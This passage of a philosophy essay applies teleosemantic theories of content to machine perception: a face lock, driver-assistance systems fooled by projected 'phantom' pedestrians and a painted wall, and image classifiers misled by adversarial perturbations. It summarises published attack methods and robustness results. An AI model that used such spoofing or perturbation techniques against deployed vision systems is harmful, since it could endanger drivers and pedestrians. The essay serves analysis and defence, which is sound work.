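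Even the classification of inputs depends on the consumer. The album normally receives image files as data, not through a sensor of its own, so data that would count as injected at the lock are genuine inputs to the album.

Dretske's speedometer example, which de Sá Pereira discusses, makes it less strange that one inner state can have two contents. A simple speedometer registers how fast the axle turns. The same rate of turning corresponds to a higher speed on a car with larger tyres, so the dial needs a different calibration for each tyre size. The axle's rotation alone is not enough to work out the speed. A consumer theorist can say that the encoder's list is similarly incomplete until we know what uses it.

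On a theory that puts more weight on the producer, such as Neander's, the encoder's function in both devices may be to respond to a certain arrangement of facial features. Its state would then mean something like *facial features arranged like this*, and would be accurate about the photograph whether the lock or the album was processing it. The lock's mistake would come later, when it treated a matching appearance as proof that the owner was there. This description suits an encoder that learned from photographs.

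It also fits how engineers divide the work. The European rules that Singal describes cover face matching, spoofs and injection separately. When a lock with a spoof detector accepts a photograph of its owner, engineers count this as the detector's error, and the matcher may have worked perfectly. We can then say that the matcher represents whose face it is, while the detector represents whether a live person is present.

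The simple lock has no spoof detector, so only its match state could carry the false information that the owner is there. The consumer theorist holds that it does. The producer theorist can say that the lock has no false state at noon and merely does something its owner did not want, and that the designer made the mistake by connecting a device for comparing faces directly to a bolt. This seems right about the encoder, which does the same thing well in the album. It is harder to accept about the match decision, because the lock uses that decision only to let somebody through the door.

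## A driving system that reacts to a projected pedestrian

Like the simple lock's match decision, the state that makes a driver-assistance system brake for a pedestrian has an obvious purpose, which is to keep the car from hitting someone. A projected pedestrian is only light, so braking for it doesn't serve that purpose.

### Projected figures

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADASs), Tesla's Autopilot (in Model X cars with two generations of hardware) and the Mobileye 630, which notifies the driver. They used what they called phantoms, which are depthless images of solid objects displayed by a projector or a digital screen.

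Autopilot braked for an image of a pedestrian projected on the road. It also stopped the car in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device issued notifications about phantom road signs. All of these were spoofed inputs, because the light reached the cameras in the usual way.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not detect a projection as an obstacle. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, accepting the camera's detections even when the other sensors detected nothing. This conjecture would explain why the additional sensors did not prevent the braking.

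The researchers also built a phantom detector that uses only the camera. It combines the results of four small neural networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. It had a true-positive rate of 0.994 and a false-positive rate of zero. If a positive means a phantom, it caught 99.4% of phantoms and never mistook a real object for one. A car that dismissed a real pedestrian as a phantom might hit her. Real pedestrians vastly outnumber projected ones, so even a false-positive rate too low to show up in a test could do more harm than the phantoms.

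### A wall painted like a road

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested the opposite error, in which a car fails to react to something solid. *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* (Tangermann) describes how a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. By then Tesla relied on cameras alone. A Lexus with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, passed the same test. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy and failed in simulated rain and fog, although *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) reports that it avoided a dummy in some conditions.

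Critics objected that Rober had used several takes, that the lidar company Luminar had supplied the Lexus, and that he had tested basic Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Some accused him of switching Autopilot off just before the crash. Rober replied that it had disengaged by itself, 17 frames before impact, and that his feet were not touching the pedals. NDTV reported that the car was travelling at 40 miles an hour. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the car was about 10 metres from the wall when Autopilot disengaged. That was already too close to stop, so the disengagement doesn't explain why the car had not braked earlier.

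Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving engaged. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y did not detect the wall on any attempt, and the driver had to brake. A newer Cybertruck, which also used only cameras, displayed the obstacle on its screen and stopped every time. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. Paul also drove it nearer dusk, when the wall may have stood out more from the sky. Carscoops notes that he did not repeat the tests with a dummy or in rain.

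These demonstrations involved only a few cars, and the software has changed since. AMCI Testing (2026), a vehicle-testing firm, drove more than 1,000 miles in fair weather with Tesla's camera-only system and found that it had improved dramatically. The firm had yet to test it in rain and fog. An ordinary road test like this reveals little about how the car would respond to a projection or a painted wall. Still, Paul's result shows that a camera-only car can stop for a painted wall in at least some conditions.

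### What has to be there for braking to succeed

We can use P for the state that makes a car brake for a pedestrian. P might represent a person in the road, a person-shaped pattern of light, or a pattern on the camera's sensor. When the car braked for the projection, P was inaccurate if it represents a person, but accurate if it represents either pattern, because both patterns were there.

Papineau's formula says that a state represents the condition that makes the resulting behaviour succeed. This favours the view that the driving system's state represents a solid body, since braking prevents a collision only if there is a body in the road. Millikan's theory gives a similar result, because braking protects the pedestrian rather than the light the pedestrian reflects, just as a toad is fed by a fly rather than by the light the fly reflects.

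The car braked for real people only when light from them reached the camera, but that light explains only how P normally comes about. Braking is worth doing because there is a body in the road. We can see this by changing one condition at a time. If the light arrives as usual but the pedestrian has already jumped clear, braking achieves nothing. If she is still in the road and a fault happens to produce P when no light from her reaches the camera, braking saves her.

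This makes the content *a body in the road*, which is less specific than *a person*. Braking for the dummy in Rober's test would have been a success, and braking for a deer or a fallen refrigerator would also have avoided a collision. If only the brakes use P, its effects don't distinguish people from other obstacles. But if another part of the car uses P to leave extra room for something that may step sideways, the wider downstream role supports a more specific content, because that response suits a person better than a refrigerator.

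The stop sign does not fit this pattern, because a driver should stop only if the sign applies to traffic at that place. Drivers should obey the electronic speed limits over a motorway, which consist entirely of light, and ignore a solid stop sign on the back of a lorry. The sign on the billboard was misleading because it did not apply to the road, and measuring its depth would not show whether it did.

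Some consumers even require content about the sensor itself. In March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the US road-safety regulator escalated its investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation concerns whether the software detects when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions reduce visibility, and whether it warns the driver appropriately. A state that triggers such a warning serves its purpose if the camera's view is poor, even when the road is empty. So Papineau's formula selects whatever the behaviour has to fit, which is not always the more distant thing.

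The formula also depends on the car having the purpose we have given it. Nassi and colleagues point out that the object detectors had not been trained to distinguish real objects from fake ones, so, as with the dog flap, training alone gives little reason to call a reaction to a picture an error. But the company presumably installed the network to prevent collisions, which makes the reaction to the projection an error on a theory that allows functions to come from design.

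### Magnetic bacteria

Fred Dretske used bacteria to show how hard it is to establish that an internal state represents a distant cause rather than a nearby one. Some ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen and contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In their home waters this steers them down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them.

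This looks like a mistake in a very simple organism. If the magnetosome's function is to indicate oxygen-free water, it misrepresents when the bar magnet pulls the bacterium upwards. But its function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On that reading, it is correct even beside the bar magnet, and the bacterium dies because following the field no longer takes it to oxygen-free water.

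The bacterium's history does not determine which description is right. Its ancestors detected oxygen-free water only by detecting the field, so selection for detecting one was also selection for detecting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of distal content. "Distal" refers to the distant things that perception seems to represent, and "proximal" refers to the causes nearer the sense organ.

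A camera-only car is like the bacterium if P depends on a single kind of evidence. The company selected P for indicating bodies, but P indicates them only through light on a sensor. The projector then affects the car as the bar magnet affects the bacterium, and a theorist can say that P worked perfectly, because it indicated the pattern of light it always indicates.

Millikan can reply that the field helps the bacterium only by leading it to oxygen-free water, so the state represents the water. The difficulty is greater for theories like Dretske's, which start from what a state has the function of indicating and so need some way to rule out nearer causes as what the state represents.

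### Adding lidar

Adding a second sensor does not remove the disjunction problem. Dretske considered bacteria that could find oxygen-free water by detecting reduced light as well as magnetic north. Their inner state could then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*, so the disjunction is between two proximal conditions instead of between a horse and a cow.

Similarly, P in a car with a camera and lidar might represent *a certain pattern of light or a certain pattern of laser echoes*. Whether the "or" is correct depends on how the car combines its sensors' signals. The table assumes that each sensor outputs only whether it has detected an obstacle, and that the camera misses the painted wall, as it did in Rober's test.

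| In the road | Camera | Lidar | Brake if either detects it | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| A projected figure | Yes | No | Brakes | Drives on |
| A painted wall | No | Yes | Brakes | Drives on |

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle stops needlessly for the projection. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the Tesla followed this policy. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle ignores the projection but hits the wall. For this second car, the proximal content would be a conjunction, *this pattern of light and these echoes*. The number of sensors does not make P represent the body in either case.

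An engineer who wanted the right result in all three rows could make braking depend on the lidar. This can make braking more reliable, but it doesn't settle what P represents, because the lidar has the same problem as the camera. It detects a body only through the laser light that returns to it, and if the same light returned when the road was empty, we could again ask whether the state was wrong or had correctly indicated the echoes.

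### Learning new routes

Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature needs to be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distal thing. A hypothetical bacterium could learn to associate oxygen-free water with a certain chemical, then a certain temperature, then anything else that proved useful. Its inner state would not have the function of indicating a fixed list of proximal conditions, because the list could always grow while the oxygen-free water stayed the same.

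Critics dispute whether this works. At any moment, the creature has learned only a finite number of routes, so one can still write out the disjunction of conditions that produce its state. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perceptual systems, which do not learn in this way. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

A car with fixed weights fails this test whether or not it has lidar, since it uses at most two routes and cannot add a third. The company that makes it can add routes. Tesla switched from combining cameras with radar and ultrasonic sensors to using cameras alone, then changed the cameras, and it wanted its cars to avoid the same things throughout. If we treat the company and its successive cars as one learning system, the open list of routes belongs to that system. But this relies on the engineers' intentions, and a purely physical theory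 of content cannot appeal to those.

A car could also learn for itself if a program adjusted the camera's network whenever the lidar detected an obstacle that the camera had missed. The network might learn to recognise painted walls from a seam or an odd shadow. This would be a new route of the kind Dretske wanted, but because the program would be correcting the camera to match the lidar, one could say that the camera's state had acquired the function of predicting laser echoes. To rule this out, the car would also need some way of learning when the lidar was wrong.

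### Means and ends

Neander keeps the idea that a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and adds a condition to exclude proximal causes. Suppose a visual system was selected for producing a state in response to both a distal object and the light from it. The state represents the object if selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. A toad's visual system responds to light in order to respond to small, dark, moving objects, so on this account its state represents the objects.

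On this account, the bacterium's magnetosome represents the magnetic field and not the oxygen-free water, because it isn't sensitive to oxygen, just as a toad's eye isn't sensitive to nutritional value.

Whether the car's network responds to pixels as a means of responding to people depends on what selected the network. The company kept it because responding to certain patterns of pixels was a way of responding to people. But training rewarded the network for matching labels, as it did with the dog flap, so from training alone it isn't obvious that responding to people was the end. If the labels came from lidar measurements of the same scene, training would reward responses that fit where the bodies were. The lidar sensor could therefore affect what the camera's network represents even if the company removed the sensor before selling the car.

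Under Neander's requirement of causal sensitivity, the second sensor can also affect what P represents more directly. If a camera-only system responds to a person's outline but not to solidity, P represents something like *a person-shaped thing*, and it is debatable whether the projection counts as one. Lidar makes the system sensitive to where surfaces are, so P could represent *a solid, person-shaped thing*, and reacting to the projection would then clearly be an error. A single sensor that provided the same sensitivity would have the same effect.

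A moving camera can also be sensitive to depth. If one tree is 50 metres ahead of a car and another is 100 metres ahead, they are 25 and 75 metres away after the car drives 25 metres. The nearer tree's image has then doubled in height, while the farther one's has grown by a factor of only 1.33. If the trees are instead painted on a wall 50 metres ahead, both images double in height. A camera-only system that uses this difference can detect the wall. The Cybertruck may or may not have detected it this way.

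Some critics doubt that Neander's condition fits her basic idea. Schulte defends her on this point but argues that the condition gives the wrong contents in some hypothetical cases and perhaps in some real ones, such as smell. He therefore revises the theory using Burge's notion of perceptual constancy.

### The same body at different distances

Size constancy, which lets a tiger keep track of a deer's size as the distance changes, is the easiest constancy to illustrate for a car. Suppose a person's image is 1,000 × H/d pixels tall, where H is her height and d her distance, both in metres. If she is 1.8 metres tall, her image is 45 pixels tall at 40 metres and 90 at 20 metres. A system that estimates her height as about 1.8 metres both times has at least the beginnings of size constancy, unlike a system that only detects images 90 pixels tall.

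The bacterium has nothing comparable, so in Burge's terms it only registers information about the magnetic field, and de Sá Pereira agrees. Burge thinks representation can't be reduced to biological functions, so he doesn't offer constancy as a way to do that. But Schulte argued in 2015 that teleosemantic theorists could use constancy by requiring the producers of sensory representations to have constancy mechanisms.

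Constancy gives us a better reason than a longer list of sensors to think that P has distal content, meaning that it represents a body in the scene rather than patterns of pixels. Thousands of pixel patterns may produce P as a person approaches, turns or walks into shade. These patterns belong together because a body produces them at different distances and angles. Garson questioned in 2019 whether constancy mechanisms establish distal content, and a critic can still say that P represents the disjunction of all these patterns. But the disjunction does not explain why the patterns belong together, so it leaves the system's organisation unexplained. Someone could also propose that the label "pedestrian" unites the patterns, though this is less convincing if the system tracks size and distance, which the labels do not include.

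A camera-only car can pass this test, so it does not need lidar to represent bodies. A car with both sensors may not pass if it merely brakes when either one is triggered, because it then has two detectors and perhaps no constancy. But if it uses both to maintain one estimate of an object's position, keeps that estimate when glare blinds the camera, and revises it when the sensors disagree, it is tracking a feature of the world through very different kinds of stimulation. In that case the second sensor supports attributing a distal content, because we can't explain how the car combines the two sensors without referring to a common object.

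A car with perceptual constancy may track real pedestrians well and still enter P in response to a flat, projected figure. If its constancies make P represent a body, then the car has misrepresented the road.

### A distance that is always 10 per cent short

Every theory so far has let us find a state's content from the cases in which things go well. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, argues that some perceptual states are inaccurate even in those cases. In experiments by Nundy and colleagues, people with normal vision judged angles of 30 degrees to be about 33 degrees. In a study by Hibbard and colleagues, people on average judged ellipses with an aspect ratio of 0.87 to be circles, even when they had good information about depth. If the state that represents 33 degrees normally occurs for angles of 30 degrees and not for angles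 of 33, it is wrong whenever it occurs under normal conditions.

A camera might always underestimate distance by 10 per cent. A pedestrian 20 metres away puts it in a state we can call "18", because the engineers intended that state to mean 18 metres. But the state's normal cause is a body at 20 metres. If normal causes fix its content, "18" means 20 metres and the camera is never wrong. Neander's means-end condition does not rule out either reading, because it excludes only causes that are too near the sensor, and 18 metres and 20 metres are both distances to the same body.

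The car's braking may not reveal an error either. Suppose the car must start braking at least 20 metres from a pedestrian. One controller uses the camera's estimate uncorrected and brakes when it falls to 20, which happens at 22.2 metres. A second engineer notices the shortfall and sets another car's controller to brake at "18", which happens at 20 metres. Both cars stop in time. On a consumer-based theory, the state "18" in the second car seems to mean 20 metres, because its controller's response suits that distance. The two cameras are identical, so any difference in content comes entirely from how the controllers use the estimate. Rubner assumes that perceptual states are of the same kind only if they have the same content. By that standard, the two cameras could be in different kinds of state while giving the same number.

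Other uses of the camera's distance estimate can give a reason to call it wrong. If the car drives 10 metres towards the pedestrian, as measured by its wheels, the camera's estimate falls only from 18 metres to 9. A component that subtracts the distance driven from the earlier estimate predicts 8. Lidar would reveal the discrepancy sooner, by reading 20 when the camera reads 18. These comparisons treat the camera's figure as a number of metres, so it can count as too low. If the camera fed only the brakes, it would be hard to say whether its estimate was wrong or just in a unit longer than a metre.

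Rubner proposes that theories of content can accommodate such cases without giving up their core commitments. Roughly, a state can represent one property while correlating with another if the second is within a margin of error of the first and there is a suitable explanation of why the correlation is only approximate. For the camera, 20 metres would have to count as close enough to 18. The explanation might be that stopping early is much less harmful than stopping late, so nobody had reason to remove the bias. The margin does not determine that the content is 18 metres rather than 19 or 21, so another part of the theory has to do that. The margin also does not cover the reaction to the projected pedestrian, because an empty road does not approximate a road with a person on it.

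## An image classifier misled by a small change to the image

Some mistakes by image classifiers are much harder to understand than a car braking for a projection that looks like a pedestrian. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known example, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a classifier that had recognised the panda now labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

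Buckner reports another experiment with adversarial inputs, in which a face-recognition network identified a woman in patterned glasses as a male colleague 88 per cent of the time. People can see the glasses but not the change to the panda image, so it is less clear whether the classifier was wrong about the panda or responded correctly to something that people miss.

### A change of bounded size

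Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a standard definition. Let f be a classifier, x an image written as a list of pixel values, and δ a list of changes to those values. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The change alters the label and is no bigger than a limit ε. A common measure of its size is the largest change to any single pixel value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 8.

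The formula alone does not require a mistake. If a classifier had labelled a dog "cat", a small change that corrected the label would satisfy the formula. With a large enough ε, x + δ could be a picture of a different animal. Stevinson and colleagues therefore add that the true class must stay the same, meaning a person would still classify the altered image correctly. So the definition relies on human judgement about what a picture shows.

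A small change to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose a toy classifier measures two features of a picture. The visible feature r, such as the shape of the muzzle, is usually 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The faint feature n, a slight regularity in the pixels, is usually 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. The classifier computes r + 20n and outputs "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" if below. An ordinary dog picture scores 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. If somebody changes n to −0.1, the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the output becomes "cat", although the muzzle still looks like a dog's.

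Lowering n by slightly more than 0.15 is enough to change the label. Changing it through r alone would require lowering r by more than 3, which people would notice. Small changes in n matter this much because n has a weight of 20, but that weight also helps the classifier label some images correctly. A dog photographed from behind might have r = −0.5 and n = 0.1. The classifier gives it a score of 1.5 and correctly labels it "dog", whereas r alone would give "cat".

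### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image collections contain many features like n. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number f(x) to an image x. Let y be the image's label, 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to predict the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image.

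In the toy case, suppose an adversary can change either feature by up to 0.2. The adversary can lower the average of y·r from 1 to 0.8, so r is robust. The average of y·n is only 0.1 to begin with, and the same change can lower it to −0.1, so n is useful but not robust. Ordinary training reduces the classifier's error by using whatever predicts the label, and nothing in it favours r over n.

To test whether real classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues took training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a new class for each image and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to that class. They then labeled each altered image with its new class, although the label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.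 They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

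Guessing would give about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers did much better than that, although their training images had seemed mislabelled.

The visible features hardly predicted the labels when the new class was random, and they predicted the wrong answer when the old class determined the new one. For example, if every altered picture of a dog is labeled "cat" and every altered picture of a cat is labeled "dog", training on these pictures might produce a new classifier that computes −r + 20n.

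| Picture | r | n | Original classifier: r + 20n | New classifier: −r + 20n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 1 | 0.1 | 3, "dog" | 1, "dog" |
| Ordinary cat | −1 | −0.1 | −3, "cat" | −1, "cat" |
| Altered dog | 1 | −0.1 | −1, "cat" | −3, "cat" |
| Altered cat | −1 | 0.1 | 1, "dog" | 3, "dog" |

The new classifier learned only from altered pictures, yet it classifies ordinary ones correctly because n outweighs r. Its scores for ordinary pictures are closer to zero than the original classifier's, so a slightly unusual picture could more easily cause a mistake. This fits the lower accuracy in the experiment.

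Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others. If the networks have learned similar faint features, changing those features should affect all of them. The researchers trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by images altered to mislead the original network.

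### Objections to the experiments

Visible features may have contributed a little to the results in the random version, where Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh got a small amount of test accuracy from them. Visible features cannot explain the results in the fixed version, because relying on them there would have lowered accuracy.

According to Buckner, Eric Wallace objected that the seemingly wrong labels came from a classifier that had learned from correct labels. The new classifier may therefore just have copied what the original had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have passed on the information. The reply seems right about the fixed version, though it doesn't establish what those features are.

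In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by predicting hidden parts of an image. They concluded that these features are shortcuts for one style of training. A shortcut can still predict labels, so this does not contradict the accuracies above. But if n described something important about dogs, we might expect it to help with other tasks too.

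Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial inputs do not use predictive features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both his result and the original one from Ilyas and colleagues. Training on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary alterations gave accuracies of 62.0 per cent in the random version and 33.4 per cent in the fixed one. They then used Nakkiran's method, which looks for alterations that mislead one network but not others trained in the same way. Training on those images gave only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial inputs could have more than one cause.

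Crawford and colleagues call alterations that use no predictive feature "adversarial bugs". To estimate how common they are, they tested each successful alteration on four other networks, which differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. About 40 per cent of successful alterations barely affected the other four networks when the limit on alterations was 3/255, compared with only 0.2 per cent when it was 8/255. Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images made by Nakkiran's method, the attacked network returned to the correct label about 86 per cent of the time, whereas about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label after the same changes.

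Suppose the toy classifier also has a bug: it responds to a pattern b that was absent from every training picture, so b was always zero during training. The weight on b started at 40 by chance, and training never changed it because it never affected the error. The full score is r + 20n + 40b. If someone changes a picture of an ordinary dog so that b = −0.1, the score falls from 3 to −1 and the output is again "cat", but this time because of a pattern that never predicted anything.

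### Features that share the same units

Recent work traces many adversarial inputs to how networks store features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 features if each feature corresponds to a pattern across many units. Researchers call this superposition. The patterns overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters for ordinary images, which each contain only a few of the features.

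An adversary can combine many small overlaps. Suppose 50 features unrelated to cats each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 50 by that amount adds 1. The change might look like noise, because it consists of small amounts of many unrelated features.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation in small networks with a layer that had fewer dimensions than there were classes to distinguish, such as 10 dimensions for 30 classes. They calculated the most damaging change from the way the features overlapped. A search algorithm found changes that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with an average similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. An attack on one network succeeded on another 5 per cent of the time when the two arranged their features differently, but 98 per cent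 of the time when the arrangements were very similar. Image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer also showed the predicted pattern. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability fell at one arrangement of the features. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, more robust versions showed signs of less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could measure it only indirectly and could not vary it. Arora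 et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a correlation of about 0.99 between one estimate of features per dimension and vulnerability. The correlation does not establish which causes the other.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains why a network can learn from relabelled images. On their view, the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new classifier can learn from. This is compatible with much of what Ilyas and colleagues found, but it implies that n may be many small side effects of other features rather than one faint pattern.

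### How robust classifiers are now

In early 2026, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 94.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.7 per cent when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train a classifier on images altered to mislead it. A classifier trained this way correctly labelled 87.8 per cent of unaltered images and 61.6 per cent of images under the same attack. With a limit of 16/255, its accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent. These results come from one network design and one type of attack. The best classifiers may do better, and a stronger attack could lower the 61.6 per cent.

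Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to make a classifier robust by changing its training images. They constructed images that kept the features an adversarially trained classifier used, and a new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way was noticeably more robust. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy was 42.2 per cent under attacks of 3/255 and 2.0 per cent at 8/255. Most successful attacks at 8/255 appeared to use non-robust features, so the new classifier had again learned to rely on them.

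In the toy case, adversarial training might reduce the weight on n from 20 to 2. An ordinary dog then scores 1.2, and changing n to −0.1 lowers the score only to 0.8, so the label stays "dog". But the dog photographed from behind now scores −0.3 and gets the label "cat". This illustrates why a more robust classifier can be less accurate on unaltered images.

### Whether the altered dog produces an error

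The output "cat" is wrong if judged by the label a person would give, but this does not imply that the classifier's internal state misrepresents anything. Let C be the state the classifier enters whenever its score is below zero. C produces the output "cat".

On a producer-based theory such as Neander's, what C represents depends on what training selected the classifier to respond to, assuming that training can create functions. Training kept the weights 1 and 20 because responding to r + 20n reduced the error. For the altered dog, r + 20n is below zero, so C is accurate. Whoever takes C to mean that the picture shows a cat makes the mistake. This resembles Neander's verdict on the pellet, which really is small, dark and moving.

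On a consumer-based theory, what an output represents depends on the condition that made it useful. Suppose an animal shelter's website uses "cat" to place pictures on its cat adoption page. This helped in the past because the pictures showed cats, and a negative score was only a means of finding them. C therefore represents *this picture shows a cat*, which is false of the altered picture of a dog.

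Both answers hold even without an attacker. Suppose unusual lighting gives an unaltered picture of a dog r = 1 and n = −0.1. The score is again −1, so a producer theorist will call C accurate and a consumer theorist will call it false. A causal theorist who counts only normal conditions could perhaps exclude tampering, but would need another reason to call C an error when unusual lighting causes it.

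The bug is a harder test for the producer-based answer. When b = −0.1, the dog still has r + 20n = 3, but the leftover weight on b pushes the total below zero. Training never selected the response to b, because b never affected the training error. C therefore occurs when the condition it has the function of responding to is absent, so even the producer theorist should call it an error. For the consumer theorist, C is false whether the adversary changes n or b.

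So two altered pictures of the same dog can produce the same output and the same effects on the website, even though, on the producer-based theory, C is accurate for one and inaccurate for the other. A producer theorist has to know how an adversarial input works to decide whether it causes misrepresentation. If it works through superposition, the case is probably closer to b, because the overlaps persisted through training as mostly harmless, and training did not select for the network's response to strange combinations of them. Crawford and colleagues' test may not identify these cases, since alterations that exploit shared overlaps can mislead other networks too.

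The new classifier from the relabelling experiment tests the consumer-based answer. It was trained to output "cat" for altered pictures of dogs. If we consider only what training rewarded, such a picture produces a false state in the original classifier and a true one in the new classifier, although both output "cat". But suppose the shelter installs the new classifier because it sorts ordinary pictures well. "Cat" is then useful when the picture shows a cat, so outputting it for an altered picture of a dog becomes an error. The content depends on the new use, as with the wolf alarm.

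### Causes that never occurred in training

The producer-based answer rests on the assumption that training selected the response to r + 20n as a whole. But the combination r = 1 and n = −0.1 may never have occurred in training. If functions come from past responses, it is unclear why the classifier should have a function concerning a combination that was absent from its training.

The same problem arises for animals. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* lists Hundertmark among the critics who argue that standard teleosemantics has difficulty explaining how systems represent new states of affairs. If no ancestor of an animal ever encountered light of one exact wavelength, its visual system might have the function of responding to all wavelengths by a single rule, or of following that rule except at the missing wavelength, and past successes fit both descriptions equally well.

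Neander tried to solve this by requiring similarities among inner states to correspond to similarities among the things they represent. Hundertmark rejects both her solution and another inspired by Millikan, which was to prefer the simpler rule, and proposes instead that functions are manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. A general disposition can manifest in new circumstances, just as a heart can beat at a rate no heart has had before without malfunctioning.

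If we extend this to training, the classifier's disposition to respond to r + 20n affected its error, so its function can cover the altered dog. Its disposition to respond to b had no effect, so the function does not cover the bug. This supports the producer-based verdicts above. However, the network also had a single disposition to respond to r + 20n + 40b, and that disposition reduced the error too. To exclude b, we have to compare this network with others that weight b differently and would have done equally well in training. That comparison seems fair, but it makes a function depend on what other networks would have done as well as on what this one did.

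### Artefacts and patterns that people miss

Some critics of Ilyas and colleagues suspect that non-robust features are just noise, while defenders regard them as real patterns in the data. Buckner suggests that some may be artefacts, systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, a passing train's horn seems to change pitch even though the horn itself has not changed. Someone who doesn't understand the effect will draw the wrong conclusion, but weather forecasters use it to measure speed.

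Buckner also compares non-robust features to the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is but misleads about the signal's value there. So a feature can be good evidence for one thing and misleading about another.

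In the toy case, n could be a fur texture too fine for people to notice, or a pattern that the network's early layers create when they process furry edges and that happens to differ between dogs and cats. Either would predict the label, and the relabelling experiment could succeed with either. Attacks succeed across different network designs, which counts against n being an artefact of one design, but not against it being an artefact that many designs share.

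This affects whether the altered picture of the dog produces an error, because the part of the network that measures n also has an internal state. If that state represents the texture of the animal's fur, it misrepresents a dog whose picture somebody has altered to look cat-like in its fine detail, but if it represents only a pattern in the image, it is accurate. If n is an artefact, it is harder to find any property of the animal that the state could represent, even though the state carries information about which animal is there.

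People's inability to see n does not make it an artefact. Buckner points out that many animals, and some people, have four types of colour receptor and can distinguish colours that look the same to the rest of us. We would not call their perceptions errors just because we cannot share them.

Buckner connects the preference for visible features to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet only the first seems worth extending to future emeralds. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution made us notice similarities like greenness because they helped our ancestors survive. A classifier has no such ancestry, so it may rely on similarities that people find unnatural. These features can still be useful, since Quine also expected mature sciences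 to replace our natural sense of similarity where other categories worked better.

### Whether people respond to the same alterations

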